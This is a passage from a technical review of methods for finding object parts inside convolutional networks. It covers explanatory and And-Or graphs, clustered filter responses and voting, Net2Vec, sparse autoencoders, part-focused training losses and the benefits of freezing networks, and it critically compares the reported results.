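These figures cover only the 500 highest-scoring patterns and, for each one, the 20 photographs where it scored highest. In VGG-16, 500 is 0.8% of the patterns. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the 500 filters with the strongest activations, which is 24% of the filters if they came from the same four layers. Both of their consistency tests use only a pattern's strongest responses, although they criticize Network Dissection for examining only the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations and say that their graph explains weaker ones too.

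Selection also helps the patterns in another way, because their score already includes position. A photograph ranks high for a pattern if the response is strong and close to the predicted position. Photographs in which the pattern appears far from that position are therefore less likely to be among the 20 used to measure how much its position varies. The formula also favours narrow bell curves, because halving the standard deviation of a two-dimensional bell curve makes its peak four times as high. All else being equal, patterns whose positions are allowed to vary less are more likely to be in the top 500. The ranking of raw filters uses only activation, so it has neither effect.

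Even without selection, limiting the area the program searches would lower the instability score. Suppose the program ignored the network and placed a pattern at random around a fixed point, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels in each direction. The pattern's distance to a faraway landmark that never moved would then vary by about 20 pixels, giving an instability of 0.063, as low as the result for VGG-16. Real heads and tails do move, so random placement would give a higher instability on actual photographs. How much higher depends on how similar the cropped birds are.

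The measure also can't always distinguish a part detector from a point that never moves. For example, two photographs, each 224 pixels wide, could show the same bird facing left in one and right in the other, with the landmarks along one row.

| Landmark | Facing left | Facing right | Distance from a fixed point at 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 50 | 174 | 62 in both |
| Back | 110 | 114 | 2 in both |
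| Tail | 190 | 34 | 78 in both |

The fixed point and a perfect head detector both have an instability of zero. Real birds are less symmetrical, but a point near the middle of the crop, chosen without looking at the photograph, could still score fairly well.

As with the And-Or graph, a fixed point and a network with random weights would be useful controls. Another would be to read the trained filters through bells of the same width placed at random. If these were nearly as stable as the learned patterns, most of the improvement would come from limiting the search. Zhang and colleagues report none of these controls, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.1398 to 0.0638 reflects parts that the network represents.

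The differences between networks don't settle it either. Patterns were more stable in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50, but this could be because VGG-16 has better part responses or because its units are closer together. Neighbouring units in the highest layer used are 16 pixels apart in VGG-16 and 32 in ResNet-50, so a pattern that moves by one unit moves twice as far in ResNet-50.

One experiment suggests that the chosen units carry information about the animal. Zhang and colleagues took the activations of the graph's second layer and kept only the units chosen by the top-scoring 10% of patterns. In VGG-16, that is at most 2,048 of 401,408 units, if the 10% refers to that layer. They set the rest to zero and used a second network to reconstruct the photograph. The reconstructions show the animal but little of the background. However, the crop already centres the animal, so patterns that mostly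 tracked position would also tend to choose units on it.

### Naming the patterns with three boxes

To attach a name such as "head", Zhang and colleagues put an And-Or graph on top of the explanatory graph. It has the same four layers as their earlier one, but its latent patterns come from the explanatory graph. People draw one box for each of three head templates. For a box centred at $p^*$, the program ranks every pattern by

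$$S(V)\,\mathcal N\big(p_V\mid p^*,\sigma^2\big),\qquad \sigma=0.3\times\text{image width},$$

where $S(V)$ is the pattern's score in the labelled photograph and $p_V$ its position there. The highest-ranking patterns become the template.

The selection is loose. In a crop 224 pixels wide, $\sigma$ is 67 pixels, and a pattern at that distance from the head's centre keeps 61% of the value it would have at the centre. A template includes 10% of all patterns (6,144) for CUB and the ILSVRC animals, but 40% (24,576) for the PASCAL animals. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. A "head" template that includes 40% of the patterns for the whole animal must contain many from the neck and body, or many that overlap.

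To find a head in a new photograph, the program adds a constant displacement to each pattern's position and averages the results. Unlike the earlier And-Or graph, this method weights all patterns equally and does not limit the influence of a misplaced one. If the displacements come from the labelled photograph, the predicted centre is the labelled centre plus the average movement of the template's patterns.

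The following normalized distances compare this method with the earlier And-Or graph, which uses part labels when selecting its patterns. Both methods had three boxes per animal.

| Test | Patterns found without part labels | Patterns found with part labels |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, head | 0.0862 | 0.0915 |
| ILSVRC animals, head | 0.1250 | 0.1344 |
| PASCAL, head | 0.1765 | 0.1767 |

The gap between the two graphs is less than two pixels in a 224-pixel crop on CUB, and practically zero on PASCAL. So the part labels added nothing to the choice of patterns. This is not very surprising, because with a single box per template, the earlier method also chose its patterns mainly by how regularly they appeared across unlabelled photographs.

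The small lead on CUB is also uncertain. In their 2017 paper on the earlier graph, Zhang and colleagues gave its error with three boxes as 0.1115, not 0.0915. They don't explain the change, which is nearly four times as large as the gap in the table.

The new graph did worse on some animals than its averages suggest. It was the most accurate method in the main comparison for 24 of the 30 ILSVRC animals, but on elephants its error was 0.174, compared with 0.125 for Fast R-CNN. On PASCAL cows its error was 0.258, and five of the nine other methods did better.

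Results differ on the stricter test, which requires an overlap of at least half. In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, an extended version of the work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) report that the new graph passed on 20.3% of PASCAL heads and 39.1% of ILSVRC heads, compared with 15.5% and 31.9% for Fast R-CNN. They also say that the new method beat even approaches that learned from part labels, but they compare it directly with the earlier graph only on distance. The 2017 paper gives the earlier graph an overlap score of 29.2% on PASCAL heads with three boxes, and the same 15.5% for Fast R-CNN. If the two tests were the same, as the matching figure suggests, the patterns found with part labels were clearly better by this measure. A fixed box size limited both graphs, so it is unlikely to explain the gap by itself.

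### Several animals, and the classifier's answer

The networks above only had to separate one kind of animal from background. The same group later trained a VGG-16 to distinguish six kinds of animal from PASCAL's other 14 categories and built an explanatory graph for it. They examined the image patches that matched each node and concluded that a node usually represented a part shared by several of the animals. This is plausible, since a cow's leg looks similar to a horse's, but the conclusion is based on the highest-scoring patches. When they varied the number of parents, 15 usually gave better overlap with the true boxes, and 25 gave smaller distances.

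In one of these later experiments, they ranked a pattern's candidate units by activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score, a common estimate of how much a unit contributes to the network's answer. The graph itself is learned only from activations and their positions, so a node for a horse's ear is not evidence that the network uses the ear to recognize a horse.

Zhang and colleagues mapped where the top-scoring half of the patterns lay in a photograph. These maps covered the animal fairly evenly, while those from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that most affect a class score, concentrated on the parts most useful for telling the animal apart from others. Zhang and colleagues count the even coverage as an advantage, and it is one if the aim is to list everything the network responds to. As an explanation of the classification, however, it would give weight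 to parts that may have had little influence on the result. The researchers describe the graph as only a rough representation of what the network knows, and say that textures, which the original network uses as well as parts, remain hard to separate out.

A year later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* that existing methods were still far from explaining why a network learns what it does. Their decision trees approximate the reasons for individual predictions, which the explanatory graph does not cover.

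## Parts represented by groups of filters

Each node of an explanatory graph belongs to a single filter, so the method can't find a part that the network represents only through several filters together. There is reason to expect such parts because, as Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec*, a layer has far fewer filters than the number of things a network may need to tell apart in a complex scene. Filters can represent many more things in combination, since even eight filters that are each on or off have 256 joint states. For example, a network with no wheel filter might detect a wheel wherever filters for dark curves, metal and anything near the ground are all active.

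The rotation experiment in Network Dissection counts against an extreme version of this hypothesis, because concepts matched individual filters more often than they matched random mixtures of filters. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and a better test is to find the mixtures that fit parts best.

### Clustering the responses at one position

One way to find such mixtures, without part labels, appeared in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015). The same group took the idea further two years later. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and left it as it was, without the fine-tuning that preceded the And-Or graphs. They studied the output of its fourth pooling layer, which has 512 feature maps. At each position they read off all 512 activations as one vector and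 scaled the vector to length 1. They then ran *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm, on 100 randomly chosen vectors from each photograph of a car (and likewise for five other vehicles). K-means looks for centres $f_v$ that minimize

$$\sum_p \min_v \lVert f_p-f_v\rVert^2,$$

where $f_p$ is the vector at position $p$. Each centre is a "visual concept". About 200 of them were enough for one kind of vehicle.

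An invented example with three filters shows what the vectors add. Wheels produce activations of (3, 4, 0) and windows (4, 0, 3). The first filter is more active at windows than at wheels, so it is a poor wheel detector. After scaling, the vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), which are 1.02 apart, and a cluster centred on the wheel vector separates them easily. A faint wheel with activations (1.5, 2, 0) scales to the same vector as a clear one. However, scaling discards the strength of the response, so a nearly blank patch whose activations have the right proportions also counts as a perfect match.

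Wang and colleagues say that the patches nearest to a cluster centre look very similar, and that together the clusters cover almost the whole vehicle. They averaged the 500 best patches for each of a few clusters and a few filters, and the cluster averages were sharper. These averages again include only the strongest matches, so they needed labels for a proper test.

### Clusters against single filters

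Wang and colleagues had annotators mark 133 parts on cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, motorbikes and trains. Each part is a square of 100 by 100 pixels on a vehicle whose shorter side is 224 pixels. The parts include ordinary semantic parts, such as wheels and headlights, and regions that nobody would normally name, such as "front bumper and ground".

A cluster detects a part if some vector within 56 pixels of the part's centre lies within a threshold distance of the cluster's centre. Varying this threshold gives a precision–recall curve, and hence an average precision (AP). For every part, the best cluster was compared with the best of the 512 filters. The table gives the mean AP over the parts with published scores.

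| Vehicle | Parts | Best single filter | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 35 | 36 | 53 |
| Aeroplane | 17 | 28 | 37 |
| Bicycle | 13 | 75 | 83 |
| Motorbike | 12 | 53 | 67 |
| Bus | 9 | 43 | 53 |
| Train | 14 | 23 | 39 |

The clusters outperform the filters for every type of vehicle, and for cars they do so on 34 of the 35 parts. Position in the crop is a less likely explanation here than for the And-Or graph, because a cluster's score depends only on the activations, not on where they occur. The filters also had more chances to score well, with 512 candidates against about 200 clusters.

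However, the clusters had an advantage because they were fitted to photographs of the vehicle being tested, whereas a filter has to serve all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Scaling the vectors to length 1 might also explain some of the gap. To check whether clustering itself helps, one could use 200 vectors picked at random from photographs of cars as templates. If those did nearly as well, the gain would come from using whole vectors rather than from clustering. The published baselines don't include this comparison. They do include a support vector machine, a classifier trained with labels on the same 512 activations. On a related test with marked points such as wheel centres, it scored 58 for cars, compared with 48 for the better version of the clusters and 38 for single filters. So the activations contain more information about parts than any one cluster captures.

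The 56-pixel radius is also generous, since the circle covers up to a fifth of the crop. Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter test that required the predicted square to overlap the true one by at least half, which allows a sideways error of only 33 pixels. The best single clusters averaged 30.6 on this test, even with the vehicle's size known.

Grouping filters did not produce one cluster per part either. Most clusters responded to between one and three parts, often similar-looking ones such as the side and front windows of a car. Others responded to sky, trees or railway tracks, and a few had no obvious meaning. A part also usually had several clusters responding to different pieces of it. A cluster that responds to the top of a wheel indicates fairly well where the wheel is, but it fires in the wrong place to count as a wheel detector under the stricter test.

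### Letting clusters vote

If a cluster fires at the top of a wheel, the wheel's centre should be a little lower. *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a voting scheme. For each pair of cluster and part, the program uses labelled photographs to record where the part lies relative to the cluster's best nearby match. This gives a 15 by 15 grid of frequencies, $\text{Fr}(\Delta)$, for offsets of up to 112 pixels in each direction. The program also records how close the best match is when the part is present, $F^+(r)$, and when it is absent, $F^-(r)$, where $r$ is the distance between the vector and the cluster's centre.

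In a new photograph, a cluster that fires at position $p$ adds a vote at $p+\Delta$:

$$\text{Vote}=0.3\,\log\frac{F^+(r)}{F^-(r)}+0.7\,\log\frac{\text{Fr}(\Delta)}{U},$$

where $U$ is the average frequency in the grid. The first term is large if a match this close is much more common near the part than elsewhere. The second is large if the part often lies in that direction and at that distance. The program replaces negative votes with zero and adds up the votes of 45 clusters, which it chose because they rarely fire in the absence of the part.

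Suppose the top-of-wheel cluster finds a match that is ten times as common near wheels as elsewhere, and the offset to a certain point is four times as common as the average offset. The vote for that point is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 1.66. If a guitar covers the top of the wheel, the cluster finds no close match there and adds nothing. The votes from the hub and wheel-arch clusters can still outweigh the background. Wang and colleagues left out negative votes so that hidden evidence would never count against a part, whereas the And-Or graph on VGG-16 penalizes patterns without an active unit.

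Like the And-Or graph, the scheme combines many weak local clues with learned offsets. But its offsets start from wherever the cluster fires, so it can find a wheel anywhere in the photograph. Wang and colleagues tested it on uncropped photographs, trying ten image sizes to find the right scale.

They also reported how many voters the method needs, which was not reported for the And-Or graph. Reducing the number from 45 to 20 lowered accuracy by 3.3%, and reducing it to ten lowered accuracy by 7.8%. A person could study ten clusters, although each is defined by 512 numbers and can be interpreted only through the patches that match it. Reducing the reach of the votes from 120 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 4.5%, so some of the accuracy comes from patches well away from the part.

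### Parts behind other objects

To test how well methods detect hidden parts, Wang and colleagues pasted cut-out animals, furniture and other unrelated objects over the vehicles. No method was trained on such pictures. Their main comparison was with Faster R-CNN, a successor to Fast R-CNN that also learns to propose candidate boxes. The first row of the table gives results for the voting scheme, and the next three give the Faster R-CNN results reported in three papers from the group. The figures are mean AP with at least half overlap.

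| Method | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 53.1 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 20.1 |
| Faster R-CNN in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* | 55.5 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 18.0 |
| Faster R-CNN in *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* | 58.0 | 37.6 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN in *DeepVoting* | 73.6 | 48.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepVoting | 72.0 | 53.7 | 42.6 | 31.6 |
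| DeepVoting with surroundings | 74.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 35.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that voting beats the deep network at every level of occlusion, but its lead is under one point in the second set of results and disappears in the third. In *DeepVoting*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2017) had trained Faster R-CNN on whole photographs instead of crops, which let it learn from the surroundings and from vehicles of different sizes. That version beat the original voting scheme by 10.3 points under light occlusion and 2.9 under heavy occlusion, although voting kept a larger share of its starting accuracy (38%, compared with 31% for Faster R-CNN).

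The averages also combine very different results across vehicle types. In the comparison most favourable to voting, with 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, voting scored 54.3 on bicycles against 37.4 for Faster R-CNN, but only 9.5 on buses against 18.2. Without bicycles, Faster R-CNN would have had the higher mean.

DeepVoting replaces the clusters and the offset grids with two network layers and trains them together on labelled parts. It is the strongest method under occlusion, and the version that also learns from surroundings beats the best Faster R-CNN by 12.2 points at the heaviest level of occlusion. Voting by groups of filters is therefore a good way to find hidden parts. The result is weaker evidence about an ordinary VGG-16, because part labels shaped DeepVoting's concepts, whereas k-means found the original clusters in existing activations. Used one at a time, DeepVoting's concepts and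 the clusters were about equally good, with mean APs of 30.4 and 28.0. The improvement must therefore come mostly from how DeepVoting combines its concepts and from better estimates of the vehicle's size.

DeepVoting can use the windscreen and other visible parts to locate a licence plate that is completely covered by a pasted image of a bird. This is desirable in a detector, but the filters involved are responding to the windscreen, and the voting layer infers the licence plate from where plates usually are.

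### Weights learned from labels

Fong and Vedaldi started from labels instead of clusters. For each of 682 concepts in Broden, they compared how well a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer could mark the concept's pixels with how well the best single filter could. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which they left unchanged.

With Network Dissection's threshold $T_k$ for each filter $k$, the prediction at position $p$ is

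$$M(p)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[A_k(p)>T_k\big]\Big),$$

where $A_k(p)$ is the activation, the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives back the single filter, so the two are directly comparable. Fong and Vedaldi scored both by intersection over union on photographs they had not used for training.

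On average, combinations of filters did clearly better than the best single filter in every layer. They matched or beat it for 91.6% of the concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. A combination should never do worse, since it could use the best filter alone. Most of the cases where it did worse involved concepts with fewer than 100 examples or objects that filled less than 1% of the picture. Even the best single filter for "dog" or "train" scored zero on many photographs of dogs or trains, often because no activation passed the threshold. These misses don't show up in a score that pools all the pixels.

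Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the filters with the largest weights and trained again. Accuracy for parts was highest with about eight filters, compared with 16 for objects and 128 for colours. (*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used the 16-filter version as a baseline.) The figure of eight depends partly on the training procedure, so it doesn't establish that AlexNet represents a part with eight filters. Accuracy for parts fell when they added more, which can't happen if training works perfectly, and they attribute the fall to unstable training on small regions. When the task was only to say whether a photograph contained the concept, results for most categories kept improving up to about 50 filters.

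Some filters also served several concepts. One filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer seemed to respond to the torsos of grazing animals, and helped to mark sheep, cows and horses. In the first layer, around 15% of the filters were each the best filter for at least 20 concepts. That percentage is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because every concept has to have a best filter, however poor, and the first layer has more than ten concepts for each filter.

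Two details make it uncertain how specific the combinations for parts are. First, Network Dissection adds up pixels over the entire dataset, whereas Fong and Vedaldi scored each concept only on photographs that contain it. A combination for "wheel" is therefore not penalized for responding to round tables in photographs without wheels. Second, the learned weights for a part can closely resemble those for the whole object. The cosine similarity between the weights for "wheel" and "bicycle" was 0.86, where 1 would mean identical proportions. For "dog", the similarity was 0.73 with "muzzle", 0.72 with "ear" and 0.72 with "tail". Fong and Vedaldi present these similarities as a sign that the weights capture meaningful relationships. The similarities do support that interpretation, but they also suggest that much of the "muzzle" combination's response is to dogs in general.

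### What can be read out and what is used

Net2Vec trains a small classifier on the network's activations. If the classifier finds wheels, the activations contain enough information to locate them, but the network may not use that information. A hypothetical layer with two filters shows how this can happen.

| Position shows | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Sheep score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 2 | 2 |
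| Wool | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rest of this network computes the sheep score from filter 1 alone. A classifier with a weight of 0 on filter 1 and 1 on filter 2 finds every head and makes no mistakes, so the activations do distinguish heads from wool. But the network does not use that distinction. Heads and wool affect its score in exactly the same way, and deleting filter 2 would leave the score unchanged.

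The same table shows why the size of a filter's weight is a poor guide to whether the filter responds to a part. A head raises both filters equally, but the head classifier gives filter 1 no weight because wool raises it too. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes a concept's *encoding direction*, the pattern it adds to the activations, from its *decoding direction*, the weights that read out the concept while ignoring others. For a head, these are (1, 1) and (0, 1) here. Net2Vec learns decoding directions. A cluster centre is closer to an encoding direction because it is an average of activations that actually occurred, but it gives no more information than a decoding direction about whether later layers depend on the pattern. Finding that out requires changing the activations and observing the output.

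### Sparse dictionaries

K-means assigns each vector to one cluster, so a position that shows a wheel in shadow needs a cluster for that combination. A *sparse dictionary* describes the vector as a sum of a few patterns, perhaps one for wheels and one for shadow. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats both as versions of one problem, with k-means as the extreme case that allows only one pattern per vector.

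The usual tool today is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to compress an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ with few non-zero entries and to rebuild $x$ from it. In the version that keeps only the $k$ largest entries,

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b'\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible and needs no labels. Each entry of $z$ is a "feature", and there are usually many more features than filters. The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are decoding directions and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are encoding directions, so this method gives both directions for every feature.

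Most recent work of this kind studies transformers, but Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied InceptionV1, a convolutional ImageNet classifier whose later layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Bozoukov trained one autoencoder for each of five neighbouring layers, with $k=32$ and 16 times as many features as filters. Bozoukov trained each one on about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten positions in each image where the vector was longest. Using only these positions saves computing time by skipping most of the background, but it also leaves out positions where a part produces only a weak response.

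Many of the features that Bozoukov found involve animals and their parts. In one layer, some respond to animals facing left and others to animals facing right. They connect to a feature for animal faces in the next layer, which connects to features for white fluffy fur and for dogs' legs in the layer after that. There, the features for animal parts typically had 40–60% of their weight on filters from the branch with 5 by 5 filters and the rest on other branches, so these parts don't belong to single filters or even to a single branch. But the evidence consists of example images, generated pictures and a few traced connections. Bozoukov reports no AP or overlap with labelled parts, so nobody can compare the features with the clusters or with Net2Vec.

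Tests on labelled parts are available only for transformers. *CFM* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a separate vector for each image patch. It scores the features on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled parts. The tests measure how well a feature is localized, whether it stays on the same part across images, and how much it mixes different parts. Researchers have asked similar questions about filters in convolutional networks.

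The results of such tests don't automatically carry over to transformers. A unit in a convolutional network can respond only to what is in its receptive field, while a transformer lets every patch exchange information with every other patch. A transformer feature can therefore be active on a patch of grass because of a sheep elsewhere in the photograph. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports such non-localized features in vision transformers, and that the patches where they activate most strongly may not show what activates them.

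Even localized features may not match whole parts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) finds that standard sparse autoencoders often split one visual concept among several features, so neighbouring patches of the same region use different features and a feature's map has holes in the middle of the object. Wang and colleagues' clusters had much the same problem, since they responded to separate pieces of a wheel or window. The 2026 paper proposes an autoencoder that takes spatial layout into account. On artificial data, where the true concepts are known, it recovered them better than the standard kind in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a frozen transformer, its features matched labelled concepts better with all four sparsity methods tested, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

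*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compared k-means, classical dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders on the activation vectors at single positions, and a form of k-means had the lowest reconstruction error in most layers. But *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows that, for a fixed number of active features, the dictionary with the lowest error can be one whose features mix several concepts. A low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a dictionary's features correspond to heads or wheels, and someone still has to compare them with labelled parts.

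## Training for parts, and what freezing avoids

A sparse autoencoder or an And-Or graph can only reorganize the responses that a network already has. Changing the training so that each filter responds to a single part is another way to get readable filters. Some of the researchers who built And-Or graphs on frozen networks also tried this, and their results show some of the benefits and drawbacks of freezing a network.

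### A loss that allows one peak per photograph

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a term to the training loss for every filter in the top convolutional layer, and for every filter in a new layer that they inserted above it. The term needs no part labels. It compares the filter's $n$ by $n$ feature map with a set of templates, one for each position $\mu$ in the map. The template for $\mu$ has the entries

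$$t_{ij}=\tau\max\Big(1-\frac{4\,\lVert[i,j]-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\;-1\Big),$$

where the double bars count steps along rows and columns, and $\tau$ is a small constant. On a 14 by 14 map, the entry is $\tau$ at $\mu$ itself, becomes negative four steps away and reaches $-\tau$ at seven steps. One further template, with $-\tau$ everywhere, is for photographs of anything other than the filter's own kind of animal.

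The fit between a feature map $x$ and a template is $\sum_{ij}x_{ij}t_{ij}$. Suppose a filter has an activation of 10 at a cat's head and 8 at its tail, ten steps away. Its fit to the template centred on the head is $10\tau-8\tau=2\tau$. If the tail response disappeared, the fit would rise to $10\tau$. The loss turns these fits into probabilities:

$$\text{Loss}=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x\mid T)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{ij}x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big).$$

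This loss is the negative of the *mutual information* between feature maps and templates, so it is low when each map clearly matches one template. Zhang and colleagues show that minimizing it reduces uncertainty about whether the photograph shows the kind of animal assigned to the filter and about where in the map the peak is. The program assigns each filter to the kind of animal that activates it most.

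The network also uses the template centred on the highest activation as a mask. It multiplies the feature map by that template and sets negative results to zero, so the tail response in the example never reaches the next layer.

Allowing a filter only a single peak doesn't by itself ensure that it represents a specific part, although *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later paper on the same loss, claims that it does. A filter that peaks on the head in one photograph and on the tail in the next has a single peak in both, so the loss doesn't penalize it. If the peaks do stay on one part, it must be partly because the filter applies the same weights everywhere and the classification task rewards some parts more than others. The loss also penalizes some good part detectors. A wheel filter should respond twice to a bicycle, but Zhang and colleagues, who tested only animals,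 assume that a shape repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part.

### More consistent filters and different answers

To measure consistency, Zhang and colleagues adapted Network Dissection. A filter matches a labelled part in a photograph if the intersection over union between the part and the area of the filter's strongest responses exceeds 0.2. The filter's score is the fraction of photographs in which it matches the part it matches most often. They merged small parts into larger ones, so "head" includes eyes and ears, and "torso" includes the neck. The table gives the average score across filters for the PASCAL animals. "One animal" means separating one kind of animal from other images, and "six animals" means choosing among the six.

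| Task | Network | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, part loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, part loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal | AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| One animal | VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| One animal | VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| One animal | VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Six animals | VGG-M | 0.502 | 0.734 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
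| Six animals | VGG-S | 0.435 | 0.601 | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| Six animals | VGG-16 | 0.723 | 0.897 | 89.7% | 91.6% |

The loss made filters more consistent in every row of the table, though not for every animal (VGG-S got slightly worse on sheep). However, Zhang and colleagues computed the scores after applying the mask, which deletes everything far from the peak. Some of the gain may therefore come from the mask, and the table has no figures for ordinary filters with the same mask.

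Location instability is a better test here because it uses only the position of the peak, which the mask doesn't move. For VGG-16 on the CUB-200-2011 birds, it fell from 0.137 to 0.076. The explanatory graph's score was slightly lower, but it covered only the best patterns, while 0.076 is an average over all the filters in the layer. These filters can also peak anywhere in the photograph, so a restricted search area can't explain their stability, as it might for the graph.

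The effect on accuracy depends on the task. With one animal, VGG-16's error rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. With six animals, accuracy improved for all three networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier. The extra convolutional layer might also have helped.

Most of the filters that Zhang and colleagues visualized in the retrained networks responded to heads, whereas an ordinary VGG-16 might recognize a cat by its fur.

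### An And-Or graph inside a detector

In *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures* (2017), Wu, Sun and colleagues put the And-Or graph inside the network and trained the two together. They started from R-FCN, a detector that proposes boxes that might contain an object and classifies each one. R-FCN divides every box into a fixed grid and averages the scores of its cells. Wu and colleagues replaced this step with the graph that Song and colleagues used in 2013, which represents the ways of cutting a grid into rectangles.

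In this graph, a terminal node is a rectangle kept whole, an AND node cuts a rectangle into two, and an OR node chooses between keeping a rectangle whole and the possible cuts. Every terminal node has its own score map for each category. To parse a box, the program works upwards:

$$f(v)=\begin{cases}\text{average of } v\text{'s score map over its rectangle} & \text{terminal node}\\[2pt] \sum_{u} f(u) & \text{AND node}\\[2pt] \max_{u} f(u) & \text{OR node}\end{cases}$$

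where $u$ runs over the children of $v$. At the top, the program divides the total by the number of rectangles in the chosen layout. It does this separately for each category, so the same box can have one layout as a cat and another as a dog.

In this invented example, the grid has only two cells.

| Rectangle | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 5 | 2 |
| Left half | 4 | −1 |
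| Right half | 3 | 1 |

For "cat", the halves' scores add up to 7, which is more than the whole box's 5, so the program cuts the box in two and gives it a final score of 7/2 = 3.5. For "dog", the halves' scores add up to 0, so the program keeps the box whole, with a score of 2. Since 3.5 is higher than 2, the program answers "cat", with a two-part layout.

The example also shows that, when scores are positive, the program is biased towards layouts that cut a box into many pieces. It compares sums and divides only at the end, so it rejected the whole box even though the whole box matched "cat" better than either half did. A later version by Wu and Song, in *Towards Interpretable Object Detection by Unfolding Latent Structures*, averages the children of an AND node instead, and chooses between layouts with values from a small added network.

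The score maps are random at the start of training, and a rectangle that the program never selects would never improve. Wu and colleagues therefore used an average at each OR node at first, so that every rectangle got some training, and switched to the maximum later.

Detection accuracy hardly changed. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the best version had an average precision of 82.1, compared with 82.0 for R-FCN, and the other versions ranged from 80.2 to 82.0. On VOC 2012, the method scored 78.4 and R-FCN scored 78.3. The later version, built on Faster R-CNN, matched its baseline at 82.1 on VOC 2007 and scored slightly lower on COCO, a larger detection dataset (38.2 against 38.5).

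These results show that the graph does little harm to accuracy, but not that its layouts are meaningful. Versions that used only averages, and so never chose a layout, reached 81.7. When Wu and Song kept only the highest-valued rectangles in each box, which should make the layouts simpler, accuracy on VOC 2007 fell from 82.1 to 80.4 for a 5 by 5 grid. Both papers show example layouts but don't compare the rectangles with labelled parts, and both list as a limitation that they have no quantitative measure of interpretability.

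One advantage of this graph over the graphs on frozen networks is that the detector computes the category score from the chosen rectangles, so the layout is part of how it reaches its answer. But the layers that produce the score maps are as hard to interpret as before.

### What freezing avoids

A retrained network can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of photographs can disagree on as many as 10% of them. Freezing the network keeps its outputs the same on every photograph, including the mistakes that someone may most want to understand.

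Freezing also preserves what the network could already do, because building a graph beside it doesn't change its weights. Zhang and colleagues started with convolutional weights trained on ImageNet, but they reinitialized the fully connected layers and trained the network on animals, so it can no longer classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

Adding parts one at a time is easier too. Suppose a filter gives 10 at heads and 4 at tails, and a head detector accepts anything above 7. If someone retrains the network to find tails as well, the filter's response to tails might rise to 9, and the head detector would start to fire at tails. One could avoid this by retraining on all the parts together, but that means keeping all the old labels. In a frozen network, the tail graph has to work with the response of 4 or use other filters, and the head graph gives exactly the same results as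 before. (This protection applies only between parts. A new template for the *same* part competes with the existing ones, so a new "grazing" template could outscore the correct side view in a photograph that the graph used to get right.)

The benefits of freezing for earlier abilities and for adding parts follow from the design, because no shared weight changes. The saving in labels was shown by experiment. The graph built by asking questions needed far fewer part labels than Fast R-CNN, which was trained to find named parts. But the part loss and the detector's And-Or graph need no part labels at all, although someone still has to work out what their filters or rectangles represent.

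Freezing the network saves computation, since a program can run it once on each photograph and reuse the activations. Training has to recompute them after each change to the weights. People can also correct the graph directly. Zhang and Zhu describe a system that shows people the latent patterns it has found for a part and lets them delete the irrelevant ones without retraining.

Freezing can also prevent overfitting when there is little data, which is one reason *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) freezes its network, a transformer.

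### Working with the filters as they are

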